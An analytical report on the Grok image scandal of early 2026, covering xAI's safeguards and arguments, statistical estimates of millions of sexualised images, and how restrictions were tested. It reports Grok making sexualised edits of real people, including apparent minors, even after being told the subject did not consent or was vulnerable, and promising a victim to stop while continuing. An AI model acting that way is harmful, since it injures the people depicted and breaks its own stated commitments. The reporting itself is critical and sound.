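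This copy isn't enough to establish what happened on X, because xAI may have given @Grok different instructions, and an image model can have checks that don't appear in a chatbot's prompt. Even xAI's official published prompts were an imperfect record. Willison pointed out in 2025 that the company updated them by hand, and that their history lacked a line xAI itself had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

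Still, the prompt matches what xAI wrote elsewhere. In the Grok 4.1 model card, the company says its policy is to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law", without refusing too many that are merely sensitive or controversial. xAI kept the same policy in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) in April 2026, three months after the scandal.

A test of clear illegal intent works well enough when someone wants help making a nerve agent, but it works badly for NCII because the request usually doesn't mention consent. A woman trying on a swimsuit virtually and a man humiliating his ex-girlfriend could send Grok the same sentence with the same kind of photograph, and Grok would fulfill both requests if it assumed good intent.

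### Safeguards at launch

Grok had safeguards when the button appeared. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filtered requests and results, moderated content, and compared pictures with lists of known CSAM. X had a system for user reports and staff who removed posts. Both companies said they took action against offenders' accounts and reported some offenders to the police.

As described, these safeguards cover most of the points at which a company can intervene, but what they checked for was too narrow. The filters included classifiers, and the Commissioner gives the example of one that checked for key words such as "child". Such a check can't catch a request that gives no age, and it doesn't protect adults.

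The CSAM lists contain hashes, which are digital fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already identified. They are good for catching someone who uploads a known picture, but a picture that Grok has just generated has no fingerprint on the list.

Consistent with this, the November model card lists filters for requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and CSAM, but not NCII. The list is given as examples, so xAI may have had other filters. xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biology knowledge and none for chemistry, when the requests weren't designed to evade it. It published no miss rate for CSAM.

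xAI limited how many requests people could make without logging in, too. The idea was that serious misuse would then lead back to an account that the company could ban. This might deter someone on the Grok website, but people using @Grok already had X accounts, and many made their requests in public anyway.

Both companies admitted that they did not check whether the person in a photograph had agreed to the edit. The Commissioner accepted that checking might be impractical on a large social network, so he concluded that the companies needed filters good enough to stop sexual deepfakes altogether. That seems right, though such filters would also block some edits that the person shown had agreed to.

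Asking Grok to stop wasn't a reliable safeguard. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over images of herself, told PBS that Grok's replies acknowledged she hadn't consented and said it would make no more, but it kept generating them. A chatbot can write a promise without any system storing it or applying it to later requests.

### The case for a permissive image tool

#### Users are responsible for what they make

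xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". In their view, the user decides what to make, for personal or artistic purposes, and the company provides the means. There is something to this. A man who asks Grok to undress a classmate has done wrong whatever xAI's filters are like, and treating the software as the only culprit would let him off.

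But his responsibility doesn't cancel the company's. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada answered that xAI and X Corp. collect the photograph and the request and process them as part of a business, using a tool they built and host. Unlike Stability AI, whose users could run its model on their own computers, xAI ran Grok itself and, through @Grok, published the result from its own account.

The City of Baltimore argues that Grok is the creator of the images because it makes them "autonomously" from short requests. That overstates the case, because the people who joined the bikini trend got roughly what they asked for. The Taylor Swift videos support Baltimore's argument better, because the tool added nudity that the user hadn't requested.

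#### Grok should follow each country's law

Musk made the legal argument on 14 January 2026, the day California announced an investigation. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s X bans Grok AI tool from creating images* quotes him as writing that Grok's operating principle is to "obey the laws of any given country or state". The rule is attractive because it lets elected legislators, rather than a company's staff, decide what adults may make. Countries disagree about nudity, and a global company that applied the strictest standard everywhere would please very few of its users.

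A rule to follow the law of "any given country" has two problems. First, the law often comes late or covers only part of the harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, bans publishing a fake nude but not making one, so a tool that only follows the law could still make one for a user to publish. Second, the rule leaves unclear which country's law applies when a man in Texas edits a photograph of a woman in London and @Grok posts the result where people in Jakarta can see it.

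Grok also did not reliably follow the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published sexualised images of minors in apparent breach of xAI's policy. Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. Both could be true, since the report concerned minors in minimal clothing, but a sexual picture of a child can be illegal without full nudity.

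Musk blamed occasional failures on "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts and said the company fixed such bugs immediately. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies these laws, said on PBS that effective safeguards are really difficult to build, even in good faith, because users find creative ways around them. That explains why some images would get past any filter, but not why AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough.

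#### Fictional adult nudity is lawful

Musk also defended the sexual setting. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes him as saying that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do. This is the company's best argument, because such pictures are legal in many countries, they show nobody real, and an adult who wants them isn't hurting anyone.

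The argument also concerns a different product. The complaint against Grok was about photographs of real people, and a company can allow nudes of invented people while refusing sexual edits of uploaded pictures of people. Grok would sometimes refuse by mistake, for example when a user uploads a picture of an invented person and asks Grok to undress her, but that user would lose very little.

The comparison with R-rated films has a weakness, because American cinemas are supposed to keep unaccompanied children under 17 out of those films, whereas Grok's app had a 13+ rating in Apple's store, according to *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review by the children's media charity Common Sense Media.

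#### Other companies' tools refuse too much

xAI sold Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The complaint about rivals had some basis. Google had paused its Gemini image tool in early 2024 after its guardrails produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and Fortune contrasted that embarrassment with the delight over Grok a few months later. OpenAI's block on faces in DALL-E 2 had also shut out legitimate users.

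However, a tool can answer rude questions and draw a politician as Rambo while still refusing to undress private individuals in images. Most people who dislike being lectured by a chatbot are asking for it to answer such questions and draw such caricatures.

Critics of Grok sometimes exaggerate how careful its rivals were. Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products to be unable to produce sexualised images, but the bikini edits that WIRED's reporters got from ChatGPT and Gemini suggest otherwise. Grok does seem to have been worse. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) describes Grok's images as far more explicit than those from the average AI model that people can easily use, and Grok also published them. Still, the difference was one of degree, and the phrase "industry-standard safeguards" makes the industry sound more careful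 than it was.

#### Restrictions threaten free speech

Musk accused governments that were scrutinising X, including Britain's, of wanting to "suppress free speech". He had also been among those who challenged a California law requiring platforms to remove deepfakes of political candidates at election time. A court struck the law down in August 2025.

DiResta and Szóka reply that talk of free speech was obscuring the company's ethical responsibility for real harm. Their argument is stronger here. Political deepfakes can be satire, and it is dangerous to let a government decide which jokes about candidates may stay online, but a fake nude of a schoolteacher doesn't contribute to any debate. A rule against such images could still allow the pictures of Harris and Biden, though someone would have to decide how to treat a sexual picture of a politician.

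### Did xAI accept the risk for commercial reasons?

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI had a "lagging product", so it "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users and marketed a setting built to produce nudity. The City of Baltimore alleges that X's executives celebrated record engagement in early January 2026 while journalists were documenting the abuse. Both also accuse the companies of profiting when they limited image tools on X to paying subscribers.

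In a statement to the Associated Press, which Rankin quotes, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and condemned explicit images of real people made without their consent. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. xAI and X Corp. had earlier told the Privacy Commissioner that they never intended to generate sexual deepfakes of identifiable people.

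On 31 December 2025, three days after the companies say they learned of the problem, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* reports that he also praised a picture of a SpaceX rocket in one. Baltimore calls this marketing for the feature that people were abusing. More charitably, he may have been joking about himself, and unlike the women in the trend, he had consented to his picture. Still, he owned the company and was treating the trend as fun while, by the company's account, its staff were running a crisis protocol.

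The public evidence supports part of Jones's case. xAI plainly used permissiveness to sell Grok, and at first it reserved the spicy setting for subscribers. "Stripped out" is harder to support because it implies that Grok once had the missing safeguards, but reporters had found them absent from the first image tool in August 2024. None of this shows that xAI wanted NCII. It may have wanted a product with fewer refusals and given too little thought to who would be harmed.

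The Commissioner accepted that both companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but found that this interest didn't extend to one that makes sexual deepfakes of real people. He concluded that with more forethought they could have offered users much the same tool at a comparable cost.

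## How many sexualised images did Grok make, and how reliable are the counts?

The most quoted estimate is that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days around New Year 2026. A more cautious estimate is at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women over nine of those days. Researchers took samples and used AI models to sort them, so the figures depend on how well the models worked and on what each group was looking for.

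### Four counts and how the researchers made them

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The group classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, and used both counts to estimate totals for all 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results.

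Conger and colleagues at The New York Times got their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images that contained women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by hand.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the affair, examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January that 8,500 users had requested. It used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

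The often-repeated figure of over 6,000 images an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher who analysed what the @Grok account posted during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gives Oh's result as about 6,700 an hour.

| Count | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
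|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53%, with no total |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours on 5–6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

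Conger and colleagues report more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gives 4.6 million for the same nine days plus 29 and 30 December, which leaves about 200,000 for the two extra days. Tweet Binder counted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, so the totals are consistent if use was already rising by the end of that period.

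This is only a weak check, because both totals may share the same faults. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites a claim that analytics services for X are generally reliable because they draw on X's own data interface. If that interface left posts out, every service using it would miss them.

### Sampling error is tiny for the 3 million

A sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million means that each sampled image stands for about 231 others. If the sample is random, the 95% margin of error for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ images is

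$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.65$ and $n = 20{,}000$, the margin of error is 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images. Allowing only for sampling error, the total is between 2.97 and 3.03 million. Dividing the estimated total by the 15,840 minutes in 11 days gives the widely quoted rate of 190 sexualised images a minute.

Engadget says the period ended on 9 January, not 8 January. If it lasted twelve full days, the rate would fall to about 174 images a minute, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate describes an 11-day period.

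### Classifier error and the definition matter more

The margin of error assumes that every image in the sample has the right label. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the AI news site Creati.ai, reports that the group's classification process had an F1 score of 95%. This is a second-hand figure, but it's useful for working out how wrong the total could be. The score combines two kinds of mistake:

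$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of sexualised images that the software labelled correctly, $FP$ is the number of other images it wrongly labelled as sexualised, and $FN$ is the number of sexualised images it missed.

If the classifier made false alarms and misses equally often, they cancel out and the 65% is right. If every mistake was a false alarm, only about 11,760 of the 12,995 images were really sexualised, and the total falls to 2.7 million. If every mistake was a miss, the total rises to 3.3 million. Classifier error could therefore shift the count by about 300,000 either way, ten times the sampling error. The true error is probably smaller, since most classifiers make both kinds of mistake. However, a score measured on one set of test images may not hold for another.

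Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, and the results confirmed the software's shares. But a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so this check would reveal only large errors by the classifier.

The definition could change the total more than either kind of error. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, and users asked for bikinis most often. Counting only nudity and sexual acts would give a much smaller number, but nobody has published the breakdown needed to say how much smaller. The group's definition also leaves out some abuse, such as sexual cartoons of real women, because it covers only photorealistic images.

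Including swimwear is still defensible. Engadget notes that many of the bikinis were transparent or very skimpy, and a woman has a fair complaint if a stranger digitally undresses her to a bikini, even one that would be acceptable on a beach. But the 3 million figure counts revealing pictures, and people often read it as a count of pornographic ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap between 3.0 million and 1.8 million comes from who and what the researchers counted. Bouchaud found that 53% of images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two suggests that about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. Applying the same 81% to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65% gives 53%, or about 2.4 million images of women. Leaving out men therefore explains about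 half of the gap, assuming the proportion of women was similar in the two samples.

The other half probably reflects a stricter test. Conger and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and their article links to an OpenAI moderation tool that developers use to catch sexual content. Such a tool may not flag an ordinary swimsuit. The two extra days in the longer period add little, because Grok posted relatively few images on them.

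Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, the highest share of the four, but Oh's count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is well below the 11,400 implied by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's total. If the 85% and the 6,700 describe the same images, Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour in Oh's data, compared with an average of about 20,000 in The New York Times' data. Either Oh picked a quiet day or the analysis missed many posts. The Star doesn't describe the method in enough detail to tell which, so the hourly figure is best treated as a minimum.

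Oh also compared Grok with the "other top five websites" for AI undressing, which The Star reports averaged 79 new images an hour over the same 24 hours. Grok produced about 85 times as many if that figure is the sites' combined output, or about 17 times as many as all five together if it is the average per site.

Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* quotes a much lower estimate from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative, and it covered only the stream of images the company had observed, so it doesn't conflict with the figure of 190 a minute across all of Grok's posts.

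AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, after X had begun restricting the tool. It didn't publish a total for those days, so the number of these images may have fallen by more or less than their share did.

### The estimate for children is much less certain

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures. The same formula gives a margin of error of about 19%, or a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900. The claim that Grok made one such image every 41 seconds has the same margin of error.

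Classifier mistakes also distort the count more when a category is rare. The sample contained nearly 12,900 sexualised images of apparent adults. If the software mistook one in 200 of these adults for a child, it would add about 64 false cases, more than half of the 101 counted. A spokesperson for the group told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*), while the results table describes the analysis as AI-assisted. Both may be true if people checked only the images the software had flagged as showing children. That would remove false cases but miss any children the software had taken for adults.

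Even a careful human reviewer can only judge how old someone looks. In Bouchaud's sample, the women had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many pictures were close enough to 18 for an error of a few years to change the label.

About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, or 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this count includes people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. Some images in the sample showed children under five, and most of the other examples involved teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves.

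Bouchaud's 30 images in 20,000 amount to 0.15%, less than a third of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 0.5%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The Center also counted boys and sexual poses, and more of its sampling period fell after the surge began on 31 December. Applying Bouchaud's share to 4.6 million images would give about 7,000, which shows how much the number depends on the method. It isn't a better estimate, because most of Bouchaud's dates came before the surge.

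Other evidence doesn't rely on guessing ages. Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026) reports that the Canadian Center for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok made sexualised or exploitative images involving children, some of whom the authorities already knew as victims of abuse. These cases can't be used to estimate a total, but they show that some of the children were real.

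### What nobody counted

#### Real people and consent

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total combines edits of real photographs with images Grok generated from text alone. Bouchaud's data suggest that edits of strangers' photographs were common, since 97.5% of replies mentioning @Grok were to someone else's post. But that figure covers every kind of mention, including ordinary questions, and the analysis classed only about a quarter of mentions as image requests.

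Bouchaud also found recognisable public figures in 6% of images and inferred that most of the rest showed ordinary users or minor influencers. This is likely, but some of the images could show invented women, whom Gemini would also fail to recognise.

The counts don't separate pictures by consent either. A classifier that detects revealing clothes would count both Musk's bikini picture of himself and the pictures of Mikomi, a costume performer who told The Star that X users had put her in fetish outfits without her consent.

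#### How many people the images show

The same person can appear in several of the 3 million images, and none of the four counts includes an estimate of how many different people the images show. The Star describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a photograph of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another asked for something more revealing, so two images of her came from one photograph. Bouchaud also found several abusive requests under one teenager's post.

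#### Refused requests

Counts of images don't show how often Grok refused requests, because a refused request leaves no image to sample. Bouchaud collected 50,000 mentions of @Grok separately from the 20,000 images, and didn't publish the share of requests that succeeded. The 3 million images could therefore have come from weak filters, or from stronger filters and enormous demand. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked, which suggests weak filters but doesn't establish a refusal rate.

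#### The standalone app and website

All four counts cover only public posts on X, so Grok's full output must have been larger. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with standalone Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Users had presumably created sharing links for these conversations, and people who share links may not be typical. The finding shows that the app could produce pictures more explicit than those @Grok was posting, but not how many it produced.

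#### Who could produce a better count

xAI is in the best position to answer these questions, because it receives the source photographs and the requests, including any that Grok refuses. X has published some enforcement figures. Digital Trends reports that it acted against 780,000 accounts in one month and had sent 1.3 million images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. Those numbers cover abuse material across X and don't separate out what Grok made.

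Outside researchers depend on access that X can cut off. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into nonconsensual sexual images on the platform. Musk also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it collected data from X for an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the center published its Grok estimate.

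### How the figures changed in retelling

Several later accounts overstate how firm or specific the estimates are. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. But 23,000 is the middle of the estimated range, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted sexualised images of people who looked like children, without deciding whether each was illegal.

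MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) calls all the images deepfakes, which suggests that every one showed a real person. Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, uses the same word for both the 3 million and the hourly figure. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada opens his findings with press reports of "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes" of identifiable people. Many of the pictures showed people in bikinis, so "sexually explicit" is also an overstatement.

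Mistakes can also understate the problem. Indicator gave Oh's figure of 6,700 images as the total for 24 hours, but it was the number per hour, so the reported rate was one twenty-fourth of Oh's.

Grok posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images, and many of them probably showed real people who hadn't agreed to be shown that way.

### How many images stayed online

On 15 January, a week after its sampling period ended, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 29 images, were still accessible on X. The 29% figure has a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way. If the sample is representative, roughly 6,700 such images were still up across the platform.

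Engadget reports that images from deleted posts still loaded for anyone who had the image's direct web address, so the 29% leaves out some pictures that people could still open.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure covers only the images of children. Bouchaud, who covered the full range of pictures, reported in early January that most were still available but didn't give a percentage. The student in The Star's report said she and her friends had reported both pictures of her to X and got no response. When she reported a different post by one of the users responsible, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. Both pictures were still online when Bloomberg published the story.

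## How long did the restrictions on Grok take, and did they work?

xAI first restricted Grok's image tools on 8 January 2026, 11 days after the companies say they learned of the abuse. X announced a broader block six days later. The flood of sexualised images in public threads subsided, but for at least two more weeks outside testers could still get such images from Grok in private.

### What changed on each access point

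| Date | Restriction | Access point | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 to early January 2026 | The companies searched for abusive posts and acted against the users responsible | X | New images |
| 8 January | Only paying subscribers could make or edit pictures | @Grok | Paying users, and free editing everywhere else |
| 8 January, by xAI's account | Grok refused to make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok | Grok on X and standalone Grok |
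| 14 January | X announced that nobody could edit real people into revealing clothing | @Grok | Grok on X and standalone Grok |
| 14 January | X blocked pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear where they are illegal | @Grok and Grok on X | Places where they are legal, and standalone Grok |
| 14 January, by xAI's account | xAI extended the refusals of 8 January to all users | Grok on X and standalone Grok | Outside testers still got such images |
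| January, day unknown | xAI blocked users from making or viewing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to Ofcom | Standalone Grok | Outside testers still got such images |
| 16 and 22 January | X Corp. gave its safety staff stricter guidelines | X | Anything staff had not yet found |
| By June | xAI improved its detection of undressing requests and of minors, ended free use of the Imagine tab, and searched social media for abusive images | Mainly standalone Grok | Some free use of the Chat tab |
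| Between January and October | xAI blocked pornographic pictures for users in Britain | Standalone Grok | Users elsewhere |

Most of the dates come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who relied on what xAI and X Corp. told him. The information about the British restrictions comes from an October 2026 statement by Ofcom.

### How long the restrictions took

Sources disagree about when image editing reached X because it arrived in two stages. The Commissioner dates editing through @Grok to about April 2025 and the "Edit Image" button to 23–24 December. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) described picture editing as a new feature. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP, says complaints began after a button appeared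 just before Christmas. Measuring the delay from Christmas leaves out about eight months when anyone could get @Grok to alter a stranger's photograph in public.

| Starting event | Date | Delay to 8 January 2026 | Delay to 14 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok could edit pictures | About April 2025 | 8–9 months | 8–9 months |
| 404 Media reported undressing requests | May 2025 | Over 7 months | Over 7 months |
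| Glamour published a journalist's account | 12 June 2025 | 210 days | 216 days |
| xAI launched Grok Imagine | July to 4 August 2025 | 157–191 days | 163–197 days |
| xAI added the "Edit Image" button | 23–24 December 2025 | 15–16 days | 21–22 days |
| The companies say they became aware | 28 December 2025 | 11 days | 17 days |
| The Center for Countering Digital Hate's count begins | 29 December 2025 | 10 days | 16 days |

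Many news reports date the first restriction to 9 January, which would add a day to the figures in the third column. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* puts the change on the night of Thursday 8 January, which agrees with what the companies told the Commissioner.

X Corp. started its crisis protocol on 28 December, seven months after 404 Media's article in May 2025. The companies then needed 11 days to put a paywall and, by their account, a filter on @Grok. If they had begun the same work after the article, they could presumably have finished it by the middle of June. Most of the delay therefore came before the companies started, and engineering explains very little of it.

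xAI could fairly reply that an article about a few posts is not an emergency, and that nobody foresaw millions of images. But filtering undressing requests doesn't require an emergency. It is ordinary maintenance for a company that runs an image editor, and xAI's own rules already banned pornographic pictures of real people.

The Commissioner considered even the 11 days too long, calling the response "insufficient and untimely". By comparison, Microsoft had changed Designer within five days of the Taylor Swift pictures. The problem was also public during those 11 days. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it put at 12 to 16. By 3 January, Fatimah reported, Grok had posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. A chatbot's post doesn't commit the company to anything, but at least five more days passed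 before the paywall.

### The paywall of 8 January

From that Thursday night, @Grok told users without a subscription that they had to pay to generate or edit images. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that the vast majority of users could no longer use the feature. That was true of public replies, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted on 9 January that the standalone app still made pictures without a subscription.

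The Verge tested free accounts on the Grok website, in the app and in the Grok tab on X, and Grok carried out various requests, including a full "nudify" and a picture of Musk in a bikini. The "Edit image" button also still worked on X's own pages. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky". The Verge did only a spot check and gave no success rate, but one success on each route was enough to show that the paywall didn't cover it.

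Charging for a feature can still reduce abuse. Most people won't pay to make fun of a stranger. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that xAI limited the tool to subscribers to stop anonymous users from abusing it. A subscription cost as little as $8 a month, but it required giving the company card details, and users may well behave better if they expect the police to be able to find them.

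But the paywall didn't change the model, so a subscriber could send the same photograph and request as before and get the same picture unless a separate filter blocked it. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, told Nolan that subscribers who use false details and temporary payment methods are hard to trace. He added that tracing an offender only helps after the picture exists. Ashley St. Clair called the change "not effective at all" and said many of the accounts that targeted her were already verified.

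A paywall should deter some users if the company pursues offenders, and there is a little evidence that it has. NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* reported in November 2026 that SpaceX was suing at least two people in the United States, alleging that they had used Grok to make CSAM. Two lawsuits are few compared with the estimated number of images, but X Corp. also told the Commissioner that it had suspended accounts and reported some to the police.

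Users could avoid this paywall without paying, which was its bigger weakness. The free tools were in another tab or on another website, so the charge mostly moved people from a public route to private ones. That still helped the women in the photographs somewhat, because fewer people would see the pictures, but it also made the remaining abuse harder to count.

### The block of 14 January

X's announcement contained two rules, both quoted by Kapoor. Under the first, the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. The second, a location block, stopped users of @Grok and of Grok on X from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes wherever that is illegal.

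Together, the two rules left Grok on X restricted only by the location block. Someone could still use the chatbot inside X to edit a photo of a colleague to show them in a bikini, without breaking either rule, if they were in a place with no law against it. Matthews (2026) noticed that the statement didn't mention the standalone site.

A location block also depends on where the user is, so a British block doesn't protect a woman in Britain if the man editing her photograph lives somewhere the edit is legal. X confirmed the block in Britain but didn't list the places it covered, so a tester elsewhere who got a bikini picture couldn't easily tell whether the block had failed or didn't apply there. In *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, the British online safety charity SWGfL welcomed any reduction in harm but objected that protection was still arriving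 after the abuse.

xAI later gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada a more flattering account. It said it had stopped @Grok from making sexual deepfakes of identifiable people on 8 January, the same day as the paywall, and extended the same measures to Grok on X and standalone Grok on 14 January, for all users.

The first half of that account is plausible. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of @Grok's images around the New Year and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January, before the public announcement could have had much effect. A paywall reduces the number of images, but it shouldn't reduce the sexualised share so sharply unless subscribers request such images much less often than other users. Some kind of filter was probably already running on @Grok by then.

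The second half conflicts with nearly every outside test. On 14 January, Musk had invited users to try to break Grok's image moderation, and reporters soon did. TechSpot reported that an undressing request in Britain could bring up a message saying Grok couldn't make that kind of image, but The Verge still got such edits there with free accounts on X's and Grok's apps or websites. Peters wrote in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* that it was still easy to get sexualised poses from photographs of real people.

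*Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* also found that some safety measures had appeared on X, while the standalone app and website still seemed to produce undressing images and pornography. According to Matthews, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics said he could upload a photograph of a person to Grok Imagine and have it put them in a bikini. These tests took place within a day or so of the announcement, when xAI might still have been rolling out the change, but that explanation no longer held two weeks later.

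### Reuters' tests in January

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, ran the only outside test of the January restrictions for which full counts seem to be public. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the test. The reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They included invented stories with the requests, for example that the person was a shy colleague or a friend's sister who hadn't been asked.

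| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok made images of one man after a reporter said the man had been abused as a child and "DEFINITELY doesn't consent", and made more after being told that he was crying.

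In the January batches, Grok often complied even when the user explicitly said the subject didn't consent. No filter can reliably infer consent from an ordinary request, but here the user had stated the lack of consent, which makes the failure worse. The batches don't show whether such warnings made Grok less likely to comply, because The Independent doesn't say how many of the ten unsuccessful requests also included them.

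The fall from 82% to 67% might reflect an improvement, but Reuters could not tell, and xAI didn't answer its questions about changes to Grok. Even if nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 10% of the time in samples of this size. The second batch, which came two weeks later, is better evidence about the restrictions because the first began on the day of X's announcement and may include requests made before the block.

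Reuters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. The results therefore cover only milder sexualised images, and Grok may have refused explicit requests more often. Across both batches, 24 requests failed, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those failures were refusals or malfunctions.

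Photographs of men may have raised the success rate. Six of the nine Reuters reporters were men, and a filter built in response to complaints about women could easily work less well on men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports a separate test by The Verge, in which a reporter uploaded pictures of himself and got undressed versions for free from the app, the chatbot on X and the website. The Independent doesn't break the results down by sex, but it describes Grok putting the friend's sister in a purple bikini, so the filter was not reliable for women either.

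### Did other chatbots do better?

Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and usually added a warning about consent. Grok, by contrast, complied with 67% of requests two weeks after its restrictions.

But only a few weeks earlier, WIRED's reporters had got bikini edits of women from both ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google may have tightened their checks in between, though neither is known to have announced it. The wording could also explain the difference, since WIRED's reporters made simple requests, whereas Reuters' reporters often said outright that the person hadn't agreed or would be humiliated. A chatbot that refuses users who admit to abuse might still comply with those who don't mention it, and most abusers have no reason to.

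The Reuters comparison shows that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests when told the subject didn't consent, and that Grok often didn't. It doesn't show that the other three would refuse an abusive request that didn't mention consent. The Independent reports that OpenAI said it had safeguards and monitored use of its tools, and that Meta said its tools would not comply with requests for nonconsensual intimate imagery. Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't respond.

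On 22 January, between the two Reuters batches, Common Sense Media updated its broader assessment of Grok, which rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". The assessment used accounts set up with teenage profiles on the mobile app, the website and @Grok. The rating also covers chat, companions and age checks, so it can't show how well the image block worked.

### Why a rule on one access point left the others open

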